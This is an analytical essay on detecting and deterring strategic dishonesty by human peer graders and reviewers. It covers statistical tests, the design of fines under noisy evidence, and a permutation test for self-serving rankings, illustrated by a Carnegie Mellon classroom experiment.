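At the same conference, two reviewers of one paper agree only slightly more than two reviewers of different papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the ratio of the variance among reviews of one paper to the variance among papers rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 1/(1 + ratio), so it fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

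Reviewers disagreed about each paper no more through 2025 than before, so growing carelessness does not seem to be the explanation. The papers' ratings had become more alike, and the estimated variance between papers fell by a third. The same thing will happen in any close contest, because ordinary disagreement can reorder competitors who are nearly equal. A small lie is also most useful in these contests.

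Many ICLR reviewers have competing submissions of their own, so some of the disagreement may be strategic, but the ratings cannot show how much. Lone low scores were common. About three in ten papers that were not withdrawn had one review at least two points below all the others, and in half of those cases the reviewer later raised the score. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell from the scores whether those reviewers had learned something or were just conforming to the other reviewers.

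### A worked example

Suppose 200 people each mark five papers out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. This is realistic, since their marks would be wrong by about 8 points on average, and CrowdGrader's marks differed from instructors' by 7.7 points on average. Honest graders have no bias, while a cheat takes 5 points off every paper. Suppose also that the organiser knows all the true scores, which gives them the best possible chance of spotting a cheat.

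The organiser calculates each grader's average error. Averaging five marks reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 10 points to 10/√5, or about 4.5. To keep false alarms at 5%, the organiser flags anyone whose marks average more than 7.4 points too low (1.645 standard deviations). A cheat's marks typically average 5 points too low, so the test catches a cheat only if noise lowers the average by another 2.4 points, which happens about 30% of the time.

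If 20 of the 200 graders are cheats, the test catches about 6 of them. It also flags 9 of the 180 honest graders (5%). If the organiser fined all 15 flagged graders, most of the fines would fall on innocent people.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate flags 5% of honest graders. The organiser wants to know what share of flagged graders cheated, which also depends on how many graders cheat, so it need not be 95%. The table shows how this share changes with the number of cheats when the test stays the same.

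| Cheats among 200 graders | Cheats caught | Honest graders flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 86% |

An organiser rarely knows which row applies. The experiments on competition suggest that how many people cheat depends heavily on the size of the prize and how easily others could notice the lie.

Marking more papers would help, because noise averages out. To catch 80% of cheats while keeping false alarms at 5%, the organiser needs each grader to mark about

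((1.645 + 0.842) × 10 / 5)² ≈ 25 papers.

The first number in the formula sets the false alarm rate, and the second sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a grader who is deliberately under-grading. The 10 is the noise in the grader's scores and the 5 is the amount by which the grader deliberately lowers them. Halving that amount would quadruple the number of papers needed to detect it.

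This still leaves 9 honest people flagged in a class with 20 cheats. If the organiser wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing even one innocent person, the usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of people tested, which allows each honest grader only a 0.025% chance of a false alarm. The cutoff moves from 1.645 to 3.48 standard deviations, and catching 80% of the cheats takes about 75 papers per grader. With only five papers, the stricter test would catch fewer than 1% of the cheats and would usually catch none of the 20.

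Few graders mark 75 papers. ALMA's reviewers rank ten proposals, and CrowdGrader's students reviewed fewer than five submissions per assignment. A student who marks four papers a week can reach 25 in a term, but that total helps only if the organiser waits and tests all the scores together. If the organiser runs a separate test at the 5% level after each of ten assignments, an honest student has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

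### Why more marks stop helping

The example has so far assumed that honest graders have no bias. Suppose instead that their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about one in six is more than 5 points too strict. Cheats vary in the same way and take off another 5 points. Strictness then accounts for a fifth of the variation in graders' errors. This is not extreme, since in the simplest analysis of the H1 Connect ratings it accounted for about a third of the variation not explained by differences between the papers.

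An organiser who allows for harshness must set a lower cutoff to keep false alarms at 5%. The table shows the share of cheats the test catches.

| Papers per grader | Noise only | Noise and honest harshness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 18% |
| 25 | 80% | 24% |
| 75 | more than 99% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 26% |

Even with unlimited papers, which would remove the noise and give the organiser every grader's exact bias, the organiser could not tell whether that bias came from high standards or from a wish to win. Because 5% of honest graders are at least 8.2 points too strict, a cutoff that penalises no more than 5% of them has to be 8.2 points. A typical cheat lowers scores by 5 points, so the cutoff catches only the 26% of cheats who are also naturally strict.

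Extra data can do harm if the organiser doesn't allow for graders' strictness. With 25 papers per grader, the cutoff is then only 3.3 points. The test catches 12 or 13 of the 20 cheats, but it also flags about 49 of the 180 honest graders. As the number of papers grows, the cutoff approaches zero, and eventually the test flags every honest grader who is stricter than average.

Larger deductions are much easier to detect. If cheats took off 15 points instead of 5, the organiser with unlimited papers would catch 91% of them despite the harshness. A test of average marks can therefore be good at catching reckless cheats, but a cheat who knows about the test can take off fewer points.

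### Comparing a grader's marks with each other

An organiser can allow for a grader's harshness as the picture experiment did, by comparing the grader's marks for rivals with their marks for other people. Suppose everybody marks five papers by rivals and five by non-rivals, and cheats take 5 points off the rivals' papers only. Subtracting one average from the other removes the harshness, but the difference is noisier than either average. This test catches only about 20% of cheats with five papers of each kind, but 80% with 50 of each, which the test of average marks could never do. A permutation test can make up for the small number of marks by pooling many graders, but it then gives evidence about the group and not about any one person.

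The comparison also assumes that a grader has no honest reason, such as taste, to treat rivals' work differently. Comparing the same grader's marks for the same kind of work before and after the rivalry changes avoids this problem. The rivalry might change when a colleague becomes eligible for the same promotion as the grader, or when a teacher introduces a prize halfway through a course.

In *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, Kotchen and Potoski (2014) used changing incentives to study a poll in which American college football coaches rank the top 25 teams. They compared the coaches' rankings with computer rankings, which the coaches' interests did not affect. Coaches favoured their own teams more when they stood to gain more money. Here the method detected self-praise, which may be easier to detect than low marks for rivals.

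A change in one grader's marks is weak evidence of intent. If a grader marks a colleague once before the rivalry begins and once after, noise alone will produce a fall of 6 points or more about a third of the time. Strictness may also drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) cites evidence that raters' behaviour can change during an assessment and that the work they have just seen can affect their next rating. A sensible organiser would check whether graders with no stake became stricter over the same period. If their marks fell by 4 points and the suspect's fell by 6, only 2 points remain to explain.

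An organiser can also check whether a grader gives closer rivals lower marks. Olckers and Walsh report that in the ranking game with 55 students, the best dishonest strategy was to put the closest competitors at the bottom and the most distant ones at the top. Suppose a grader's own work is worth 70, the class average. The table shows the errors different graders might make, ignoring noise.

| Grader | Work worth 85 | Work worth 70 | Work worth 55 |
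|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Careless, gives everybody 70 | −15 | 0 | +15 |
| Strategic, marks down close rivals | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Only strategic graders are harshest on work of about their own standard. Students in the online course had little reason to compete, and they were least biased when they marked work of a similar standard to their own. This suggests that honest graders are not often harshest on such work.

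But the pattern is much less clear when the grader is the best student in the class. That student's close rivals are the other top students, whose work is also marked down by careless graders and by honest ones who mark towards the middle. With five papers, the organiser would have one or two marks in each column, each with 10 points of noise.

### How a cheat adapts

The calculations so far assume that cheats do not respond to the test, but a cheat who expects one can keep each lie within the range of ordinary error. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes the opposite form of dishonesty, in which reviewers raise scores for accomplices. A careful reviewer can give an accomplice a score that is high for the paper but normal for that reviewer, so a test of the reviewer's own distribution of scores finds nothing. A grader can likewise give a mark that is low for the work but normal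 for that grader. A cheat can also lie about qualities that are hard to check, as the students rating envelopes did. Wang and colleagues give the example of harsh judgements of novelty or significance in research.

Staying hidden limits what a cheat can gain. If four people mark each paper, taking 5 points off a rival lowers the rival's average by only 1.25 points. Suppose the cheat and the rival are equally good and every mark has noise of 10 points. The deduction then raises the cheat's chance of finishing ahead from 50% to about 57%, or to about 60% if only two people mark each paper.

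A grader can also escape notice by lowering only the marks that could change a decision. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that if ICLR 2026 had simply accepted the papers with the highest average scores, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level would have reversed the decision on about 30% of submissions. A reviewer who can guess which papers are near the cutoff has no reason to under-grade the rest, although at a conference that large, reversing one decision would hardly improve the chances of the reviewer's own paper.

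In the worked example, a cheat who takes 5 points off one decisive paper and marks the other four honestly lowers the average error by only 1 point. Even if graders did not differ in harshness, a test of average marks would catch this cheat 8% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest grader. A cheat who takes 15 points off the one paper would still escape about five times in six. The organiser could look for single marks at least 15 points too low, but random error gives 29% of honest graders at least one such mark among five.

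A cheat can also hide lowered marks by raising others. Suppose the cheat takes 10 points off the closest rival's paper and adds 2.5 points to each of the other four. These changes leave the average error unchanged, so the test flags the cheat as often as an honest grader, 5% of the time. The extra points don't hurt the cheat if the other four people are too far behind to catch up. Checking the spread of the errors instead of their average would help little, because the cheating raises the typical error only from 10 points to about 11, and some honest graders have typical errors larger than that.

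## What happens when penalties rest on imperfect evidence

An organiser who catches only 30% of cheats, as in the worked example above, may still deter them with a large enough fine. The obvious rule is to forgive errors within a tolerance band and fine anyone whose marks average below it. Economists have studied rules like this since the 1970s as problems of hidden action, in which someone must reward or punish conduct they cannot see.

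### How large the fine must be

The same grader as before marks five papers with random errors of about 10 points, and the organiser knows the true scores. Suppose the grader under-grades by *d* points on average and gains *g* from each of those points. The grader's average error has a standard error of *s*, about 4.5 points here. The organiser charges a fine *F* if the marks average more than *k* points too low.

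Under-grading already accounts for *d* of those points, so noise has to supply only the other *k* − *d*. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of a fine is Φ((d − k)/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The grader's expected payoff is

g × d − F × Φ((d − k)/s).

An honest grader who starts to under-grade gains *g* for each point. Each point also raises the expected fine, at first by F × φ(k/s)/s, where φ is the height of the normal curve. Honesty is therefore better than a small lie only if

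F ≥ g × s / φ(k/s).

Honest graders still fall below the band with probability Φ(−k/s). If the organiser sets the smallest fine that deters small lies, an honest grader expects to pay

g × s × Φ(−k/s) / φ(k/s).

If the band's edge is at 1.645 standard errors, the false alarm rate is 5%, the fine is 9.7*gs* and the honest grader's expected payment is 0.48*gs*. Moving the edge to 3 standard errors raises the fine to 226*gs* but lowers the expected payment only to 0.30*gs*. The table uses a value of $1 per point to the grader.

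| Edge of band (points too low) | Honest graders fined | Smallest fine | Honest grader's expected fine | Average under-grading that pays anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 16% | $18 | $2.93 | Above 15 points |
| 7.4 | 5% | $43 | $2.17 | Above 41 points |
| 10.4 | 1% | $168 | $1.68 | None on a 100-point scale |
| 13.4 | 0.1% | $1,009 | $1.36 | None on a 100-point scale |
| 17.9 | 0.003% | $33,400 | $1.06 | None on a 100-point scale |

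Moving the edge of the band from 7.4 to 13.4 points multiplies the fine needed to deter under-grading by 23. When the band is wide, lowering a grade by one point hardly changes the chance of crossing the edge, so only a very large fine deters it.

The last column is there because the formula deters small lies but not necessarily large ones. Once a fine is nearly certain, further under-grading adds almost nothing to the expected fine and still earns $1 a point. If all five papers are worth 70 and the band ends at 7.4 points, a grader who gives every paper zero gains $70 and pays $43. The organiser can prevent this by adding a much larger fine for marks that average more than 20 points too low. This poses little risk to honest graders, whose marks would be that low by chance only about four times in a million.

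The organiser also has to guess what a point is worth to a grader. If it is worth $2 to a grader in a close contest and the fine is $43, that grader does best to under-grade by about 2.2 points, which is less than the noise in a single mark.

### When everyone who pays is innocent

If the fine works as intended, nobody deliberately under-grades. Noise still puts 5% of honest graders below the band, so in a class of 200 the organiser fines about ten people, all innocent, and collects about $434. In the earlier example with 20 cheats, 40% of the people flagged were guilty. If the fine had deterred all 20, none of the people flagged would have been guilty.

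An organiser who understands this may want to cancel the fines, but graders who expected that would have no reason to stay honest next time. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same difficulty in cartels, whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand is weak. In their model, any price below an agreed level sets off a price war, in which every firm produces more and earns less for a fixed time.

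The threat of a price war is strong enough that "no firm ever defects", but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they fight the war anyway because each would otherwise start to overproduce. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry with weekly prices in which a ten-week price war happens about once a year. Their figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

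A cartel in this model cannot punish one firm alone, whereas an organiser can fine individuals. In both cases it may be better to tolerate some cheating. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer or shorter. An organiser could halve the $43 fine to about $22. Graders to whom a point is worth $1 would then under-grade by about 2.2 points, but an honest grader's expected fine would fall from $2.17 to $1.08. If everybody under-graded by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The organiser would need the extra fine for extreme marks even more, since under-grading by more than about 21 points would now be profitable.

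The organiser can also return the money. Sharing the $434 equally gives each of the 200 graders $2.17, so an honest grader breaks even on average. The incentive to be honest stays the same because everyone gets the same refund whatever they did. But ten innocent people still lose about $41 each overall, and the refund does not remove the accusation against them. The average loss is therefore easier to fix than the risk and the unfairness to unlucky graders.

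Fining honest people also weakens deterrence. In the standard theory that Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out, a person who cares only about average gains will refrain from an offence if

fine > gain / (1 − chance of a false alarm − chance of escaping).

A cheat who takes off 5 points gains $5 in the example, and escapes 70% of the time. With 5% false alarms, the fine must exceed $20. Raising either error by five percentage points raises this to $25, because a person who may be fined anyway has less to lose by cheating. (The $43 fine is larger because it must also deter lies of a point or two, which are harder to detect.)

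For people who dislike risk, wrongful punishment does more harm than missed offenders, because an innocent person has no gain from cheating to offset the loss. Rizzolli and Stanca ran two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from each other under different chances of both errors. Both errors weakened deterrence, wrongful punishment more so. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' risk-adjusted gain from stealing, so they found no sign of a special aversion to wrongful punishment.

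### Rare fines that ruin people

In the table, the honest grader's expected fine falls as the band widens, and with unlimited fines it would approach zero. The economist James Mirrlees proved a general version of this in work from 1975. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes the result as a series of increasingly lenient standards, each with a harsher punishment. If there is no limit to how badly the punishment can hurt, the series gets as close as one likes to the outcome the organiser could achieve by seeing everything.

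The fine works because extreme results are strong evidence of cheating when noise is normally distributed. Marks averaging 7.4 points too low are 3.4 times as likely from a cheat who takes off 5 points as from an honest grader, and marks averaging 17.9 points too low are 47 times as likely. Holmström remarks that the organiser in the model has nothing to infer, since they know the fine has already made everyone grade honestly. The best rule still treats the marks as a statistician would treat evidence.

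Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic". It is unrealistic for peer assessment partly because an organiser can't take $33,400 from a student or reviewer. If the most an organiser can withhold is a $200 marking fee, the widest band that still deters small lies ends just under 11 points below the true scores. With less than about $11 to withhold, no band deters small lies.

The other reason is that real errors include blunders, which the normal curve leaves out. Suppose one in every 200 honest graders mistakenly marks out of 10 instead of 100 and so gives a grade below every band in the table. An honest grader's expected fine then changes as follows.

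| Edge of band (points too low) | Normal noise only | With one blunder in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | $2.93 | $3.01 |
| 7.4 | $2.17 | $2.37 |
| 10.4 | $1.68 | $2.51 |
| 13.4 | $1.36 | $6.40 |
| 17.9 | $1.06 | $168 |

The widest band is now by far the worst for honest graders. An extreme mark is weaker evidence of cheating than before, so a huge fine for it mostly punishes graders who were confused. An organiser who is unsure how often blunders happen would do better with a moderate band and a moderate fine.

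### Pressure to mark high

A fine based only on low marks gives graders a reason to raise their marks. The incentive is strongest for graders with no rival to hurt, because they gain nothing from low marks and still risk the fine. By adding 5 points to every paper, such a grader cuts the chance of a fine from 5% to 0.3% and saves about $2 in expected fines. Conscience is the grader's only reason not to add 10 or 20 points.

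Graders with rivals will also inflate grades if the fine is larger than needed to keep them honest. Doubling the $43 fine gives them an incentive to add about 1.7 points. Because the temptation to cheat differs between people, a fine large enough to deter the most tempted will be too large for everyone else. The resulting inflation hides the differences between good and excellent work.

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students whose early homework was easy and often deserved full marks. Later, more and more students gave full marks to everything they reviewed, and 60% did so on the thirteenth assignment. Part of each student's grade depended on agreeing with other reviewers, so careful students who gave lower marks lost out. The penalty was for disagreement rather than under-grading, but the case shows how readily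 students turn to high marks when low ones are risky.

An organiser can remove the reason to inflate by also fining anyone whose marks average more than 7.4 points too high. A grader without rivals then does best by marking accurately. But a grader with rivals still has a reason to mark slightly low, because a small reduction lowers the risk of the fine for high marks by about as much as it raises the risk of the fine for low marks, and so adds almost nothing to the expected fines. With a $43 fine on each side, this grader under-grades by 1.4 points. Doubling both fines halves the under-grading to 0.7 points but raises an honest grader's expected fines from $4.34 to $8.67.

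Changing the amounts doesn't solve this problem. Accurate marking is a grader's best choice only if one more point of under-grading adds exactly as much to the expected penalty as it is worth to that grader. That increase would have to be $1 for a grader with a rival and zero for a grader without one, and the same penalty can't do both. Without noise, a penalty that started abruptly at the true score could keep both graders honest, but noise smooths out the expected penalty. The organiser would have to know who the rivals are and fine them differently.

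### Making the fine fit the error

Arguably, the fine should grow with the size of the error instead of being flat. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), which studies how to pay someone whose effort is hidden, gives theoretical support for this. Under the best contract, the penalty or bonus depends on how strongly the result suggests that the person did not do what was agreed, after allowing for their dislike of risk. If the noise is normally distributed, the strength of that evidence is proportional to how far a grader's average error is from zero.

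Suppose the organiser keeps the 7.4-point band but fines graders for each point beyond it. The fine must be $20 a point to deter small lies. Large lies are then no longer profitable, because each further point is more likely to be fined than the last. The honest grader's expected fine falls a little, from $2.17 to $1.87, and the 5% of honest graders who are fined pay $37 on average instead of $43.

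The organiser could instead drop the band and charge $2 for every point below the true scores. Half of all honest graders would then pay a fine, averaging about $7 each, and the expected cost to an honest grader would rise to $3.57. A proportional fine can spare everyone a heavy loss, but more honest graders pay, and they pay more in total. Graders without rivals also remain just as eager to inflate scores.

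Holmstrom proves that any signal, however noisy, can improve a contract if it adds information about a person's conduct and is free to collect and use. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman should earn more if a machine failed because of a part outside his control. For peer assessment, this suggests a smaller fine when other graders made the same error on the same paper, since very large errors in CrowdGrader came more often from submissions that were hard to grade. The organiser would need some assurance that the other graders were not also rivals.

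### Judging a longer record

The other common reply is that the organiser should wait and judge a grader on many marks. Judging five assignments together reduces the standard error from 4.5 points to 2. An honest grader's expected fines over the whole period fall from $10.84, when each assignment is fined separately, to $4.85. The improvement grows only with the square root of the number of papers.

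Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, shows that the dilemma can disappear when the situation repeats endlessly. In the model, a person may commit an offence by accident, such as leaving income off a tax return, and the authorities cannot tell accidents from deliberate offences. They know how often accidents happen, and they punish an offence only if the person's past rate of offences exceeds the accident rate by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest person is almost certain to be punished only a finite number of times, and no one gains in the long run by offending deliberately.

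The margin has to shrink, because otherwise a person could keep offending at a rate just inside it and almost never be punished. Some margin is still needed, or an honest person would keep being punished forever.

If a mark more than 10 points too low counts as an offence, an honest grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points offends on 16% of marks. With roughly the smallest margin that Rubinstein's theorem allows, the organiser would tolerate an offence rate of 24% after 50 marks and 18% after 1,000. A cheat who takes 5 points off every paper offends on 31% of marks and would usually exceed the limit within 50 marks. A cheat who takes off 2 points offends on 21%, and the limit takes about 150 marks, or 30 assignments of five papers, to fall that low.

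The theorem also depends on knowing how often an honest person offends. A grader who is honestly 5 points too strict also offends 31% of the time, and would keep being fined indefinitely. Honest strictness also limits how much the organiser gains by pooling marks under the original flat fine. Suppose this strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and graders do not know how strict they are. The honest grader's expected fine is then $3.25 per assignment with five papers, and falls only to $2.42 with unlimited papers.

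*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about large amounts of data. It compares payment schemes by how quickly the loss from not seeing a person's conduct disappears as data accumulate. A simple pass-or-fail payment removes this loss as quickly as the best possible scheme, provided the pass mark is as lenient as it can be while still deterring cheating. Leniency matters because, with plentiful data, failing honest people becomes the main source of loss. Payments that rise steadily with the measured result remove the loss much more slowly.

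This favours a band and a flat fine over a graded fine, but only when there are a great many independent marks. A strict grader breaks that condition because their errors all lean the same way. How quickly more data helps also depends on the lie that is hardest to detect, and people in the model have only a limited list of actions. Since a real grader can lie by very little, and small lies take far more papers to detect, the gains from more data may come slowly.

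Judging a grader on a long record can also make cheating easier. Holmström notes in his lecture that a salesperson with a monthly target may shift sales into the next month once the target is met or out of reach. Suppose an organiser judges 25 papers together and allows an average shortfall of 3.3 points, or 82 points in total. A grader who learns that the first 20 marks were a total of 40 points too high can take about 120 points off the last five papers before reaching the limit. In Rubinstein's endless game, these low marks would hardly affect the long-run average, but a course ends, and the last assignment may decide the ranking.

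Holmström notes that a scheme that pays the same for every unit does not encourage this kind of timing. An equivalent scheme for graders would penalise every point too low and reward every point too high, so graders without rivals could earn the reward by inflating the marks they give.

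## Testing a whole group for self-serving rankings

An organiser who cannot tell whether a particular grader is cheating may still be able to tell whether anyone in a group is. The experiments described earlier did this by comparing groups with different incentives, but most organisers have one class and one set of incentives. The test that Stelmakh and colleagues published in 2021 works with a single class. It checks whether people rank one another in ways that help their own work more than chance would explain. The test does not measure accuracy, so a class of terrible judges should pass as long as their mistakes do not favour themselves.

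### Rankings as evidence

In the earlier example, no number of marks could separate harshness from cheating. Rankings avoid this problem because a grader who takes ten points off everything puts the works in the same order as a grader who takes off nothing. However, rankings don't show how good the works are overall, so ten excellent works receive the same list of places as ten poor ones.

Rankings also make it pointless to disguise low marks by raising other marks, because every grader gives exactly one first place, one second place and so on. The only remaining evidence is which place each person received and how that relates to the grader's own work.

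A grader who cheats by ranking, unlike one who cheats by scoring, has to know how rivals' works compare with their own. Stelmakh and colleagues illustrate this with five graders who each rank three of the others' works. One cheats, the rest are honest, and nobody makes mistakes. No fixed way of rearranging the true order, such as always reversing it, beats honesty for every position the cheat's own work might hold.

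Suppose 20 people compete with works whose true values run from 1 to 20, and each person ranks four of the others' works. A first place counts as one point, a second place as two, and so on, and the work with the fewest points from its four rankers finishes first. This is a version of the Borda count. One player, whose own work is worth 10, has to rank works worth 16, 12, 7 and 2.

An honest player ranks them in that order. In what Stelmakh and colleagues call the "distance" strategy, the player ranks the works from furthest from their own value to closest, which gives 2, 16, 7, 12. Suppose the player's own work has 10 points, and the other three rankers have already given the rivals about as many points as honest rankers would on average.

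| Value of the work | Points from the other three rankers | Total if the player is honest | Total under the distance strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 13 |

After an honest ranking, the works worth 16 and 12 both finish ahead of the player. The distance strategy pushes the work worth 12 behind the player. It also gives the weakest work three extra points, but this doesn't hurt the player because that work is too far back to catch up. If eight other works finish ahead either way, the player moves from 11th place to 10th.

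### How the test works

Honest graders rank works by reading them, so they would return the same ranking whichever work in the competition was their own. A player using the distance strategy returns a ranking that depends on the player's own value. The null hypothesis is therefore that each grader's ranking is statistically independent of the works that grader wrote, and the alternative is that at least one grader's ranking is not.

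For each grader, the organiser calculates

own position under the submitted ranking − average own position under a random ranking of the same works.

First place is position 1, so a negative number means the ranking helped its author. In the example, a random ranking always leaves the work worth 16 ahead of the player and never puts the works worth 7 and 2 ahead. The work worth 12 finishes ahead half the time, when it is ranked first or second. If it is ranked third, it ties with the player's work and they share a position. The player's average position under a random ranking is therefore 10.5. The distance strategy contributes 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, and the honest ranking contributes 11 − 10.5 = +0.5.

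The organiser adds up these contributions over the whole class. A negative total does not prove anything by itself, because an honest ranking can help or hurt its author, depending on which works the author received. So the organiser needs to know what totals an honest class would produce.

To find out, the organiser reshuffles the authors' names among the works so that nobody becomes the author of a work they ranked. The rankings and the list of who ranked what stay the same. Suppose the reshuffle gives our player a work worth 3, with 15 points. The ranking 2, 16, 7, 12 now hurts the player, because it lifts the work worth 2 to 13 points and puts it ahead of the player's supposed work. The contribution changes from −0.5 to +0.5. There is no particular reason why a ranking designed to help the author of a work worth 10 would help anybody else.

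The organiser repeats the reshuffle many times, calculates a total each time, and concludes at the 5% level that manipulation took place if the real total is among the lowest 5%. Even a small class has far too many possible reshuffles to try them all, so Stelmakh and colleagues sampled 100. Their rule raises an alarm if the real total is below the sixth lowest of the 100. This allows a false alarm rate of up to 6 in 101, or nearly 6%. An organiser can bring the rate under 5% by counting the real total as one of the reshuffled ones.

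Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is no higher than the chosen level, for any class size and any rule for combining the rankings. The proof assumes that the organiser assigns works to graders at random and that honest graders' errors are unrelated to their own work. Random assignment makes every arrangement of authors that fits the list of who ranked what equally likely to be the real one. If the rankings do not depend on authorship either, the real total is a random draw from the reshuffled totals, and it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 5%. Unlike the earlier calculations for individual graders, this one does not need normally distributed errors of a known size.

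The calculation so far works out each person's final position from everybody's submitted rankings. If many people are cheating, one cheat's ranking may not help that cheat because of how the others ranked. The organiser can avoid this by getting impartial rankings of the same works from people with no stake, then testing each grader's ranking as if everyone else had ranked impartially. An instructor can produce these impartial rankings from their own marks. But an instructor who has marked every piece of work hardly needs the students' rankings to decide grades, so this version makes most sense as a one-off trial to find out whether a course has a problem.

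### Fifty-five students told to cheat

To see whether the test could detect real people's lies, Stelmakh and colleagues ran the 20-player game above with 55 students from a graduate course on artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. They told the students to manipulate their rankings, because they expected most people to be honest in a real class. Each student played five rounds, with a new value in each. In the first four, students played against computer players that always ranked honestly, and afterwards learned whether their ranking had improved their expected position. In the fifth, they knew they were playing against other students who were also cheating.

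For each round, the researchers drew 20 of the 55 students, one for each place in the game, and ran the test on their rankings. They repeated this a thousand times. The table shows the two most popular strategies, as shares of the players whose strategy the researchers could classify, and how often the test raised an alarm.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
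| Reversed the true order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Distance strategy | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Alarms, with impartial rankings | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Alarms, without them | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Half of the classified players began by reversing the true order. This helps the author of a strong work, whose rivals are near the top, but hurts the author of a weak one by about as much, so it gains nothing on average over all positions. As they received feedback, and a hint after the second round, nearly everyone moved to the distance strategy, which helps wherever the player's own work ranks.

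In the last round, 16% of classified players anticipated that the others would use the distance strategy and tried to counter it. If everyone uses the distance strategy, the best and worst works both finish well, because they are far from most players' own values, and the average ones finish badly. The counter-strategy treats works near either end of the scale as the strong ones and applies the distance strategy to this new order. For the player worth 10 in the example, it gives the same ranking as the distance strategy. The researchers could not classify 18 of the 55 students in this round, compared with four to seven in each of the other rounds, and they concluded that many students did not know what to do.

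The test with impartial rankings detected self-serving rankings in most of the trials in the first four rounds, and in all of them in round four. In round five it did so in only 9% of trials, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this to bad luck. Each round used a single random assignment of who ranked whom, and some assignments leave most players unable to improve their position whatever they do. The test detects rankings that helped the players who made them, so there was little for it to detect.

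They checked this explanation by simulating 1,000 new assignments for each round, with artificial players using the students' strategies in the same proportions. With impartial rankings, the test detected manipulation at a rate well above the 5% level in every round, including the fifth. Most players in that round were still using the distance strategy, and the counter-strategy also works well against honest opponents. By the same reasoning, the perfect result in round four may be partly due to a lucky assignment.

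Without impartial rankings, the test did badly, raising fewer alarms in rounds two and four than it would have on an honest class. The students had chosen rankings that would work against honest players, but this version measured how well those rankings worked against 19 other cheats. In the simulations the test did somewhat better, though still much worse than with impartial rankings. Its power did not fall steadily as the researchers added honest players, so an organiser cannot use the alarm rate to estimate how many people are cheating.

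### Graders who make mistakes

Unlike real graders, the players knew the exact value of every work they ranked. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which each grader saw the values with random errors that had a standard deviation of 3 points. With errors of this size, a grader puts two works whose values differ by 3 points in the wrong order about 24% of the time. The test with impartial rankings remained strong. It also worked when the impartial rankings themselves contained errors of this size, but it became useless when those rankings were random.

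This noise is fairly mild. Two such graders would put a randomly chosen pair of the 20 works in the same order about 81% of the time. At the ALMA observatory, Carpenter and Corvillón found that two reviewers agreed on the order of a pair only 56% to 57% of the time, when coin flips would produce 50%. The observatory's expert panels had agreed no more often before they met to discuss the proposals. If there is a true order and each reviewer is equally likely to get any pair right, this level of agreement means that each reviewer gets about 68% of pairs right. The test would probably have much less power among astronomers than it had in the simulations. The noise itself would not raise the false alarm rate, because the proof does not depend on how large the errors are.

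The proof assumes that errors are unrelated to the grader's own work, but in classrooms they probably are related. Piech and colleagues' models allow better students to be more reliable graders. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated such honest classes in two ways. In one, the ten students with the best work made no errors and the other ten did. In the other, errors grew steadily as the quality of the grader's own work fell. False alarms stayed within 5% in both. This is because students with strong work would gain most by reversing the order, so ranking accurately does not help them.

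These simulations vary the size of the errors but not their direction. Suppose a student's work is worth 10 because of a mistaken step in a proof. The student still believes in that step, and honestly thinks that the two classmates who avoided it, with works worth 16 and 12, are wrong. The student might rank the four works 7, 2, 16, 12. In the example above, the work worth 12 then has 11 points and finishes behind the student's own, which moves up to 10th place. The student contributes −0.5 to the total, the same as the cheat. If many students share the misconception, the test could flag an honest class. A marking guide that explains the mistake would reduce this risk, and an organiser should probably check for shared errors before concluding that anybody lied.

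### Assignments that are not random

Random assignment is easy to arrange in a classroom. The organiser may even fix who ranks whom in a pattern, such as one that links the whole class, as long as people take their places in it at random. Conferences and observatories, however, generally match reviewers to work in their own field. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* that about 90% of the 2021 assignments suited the reviewer's expertise.

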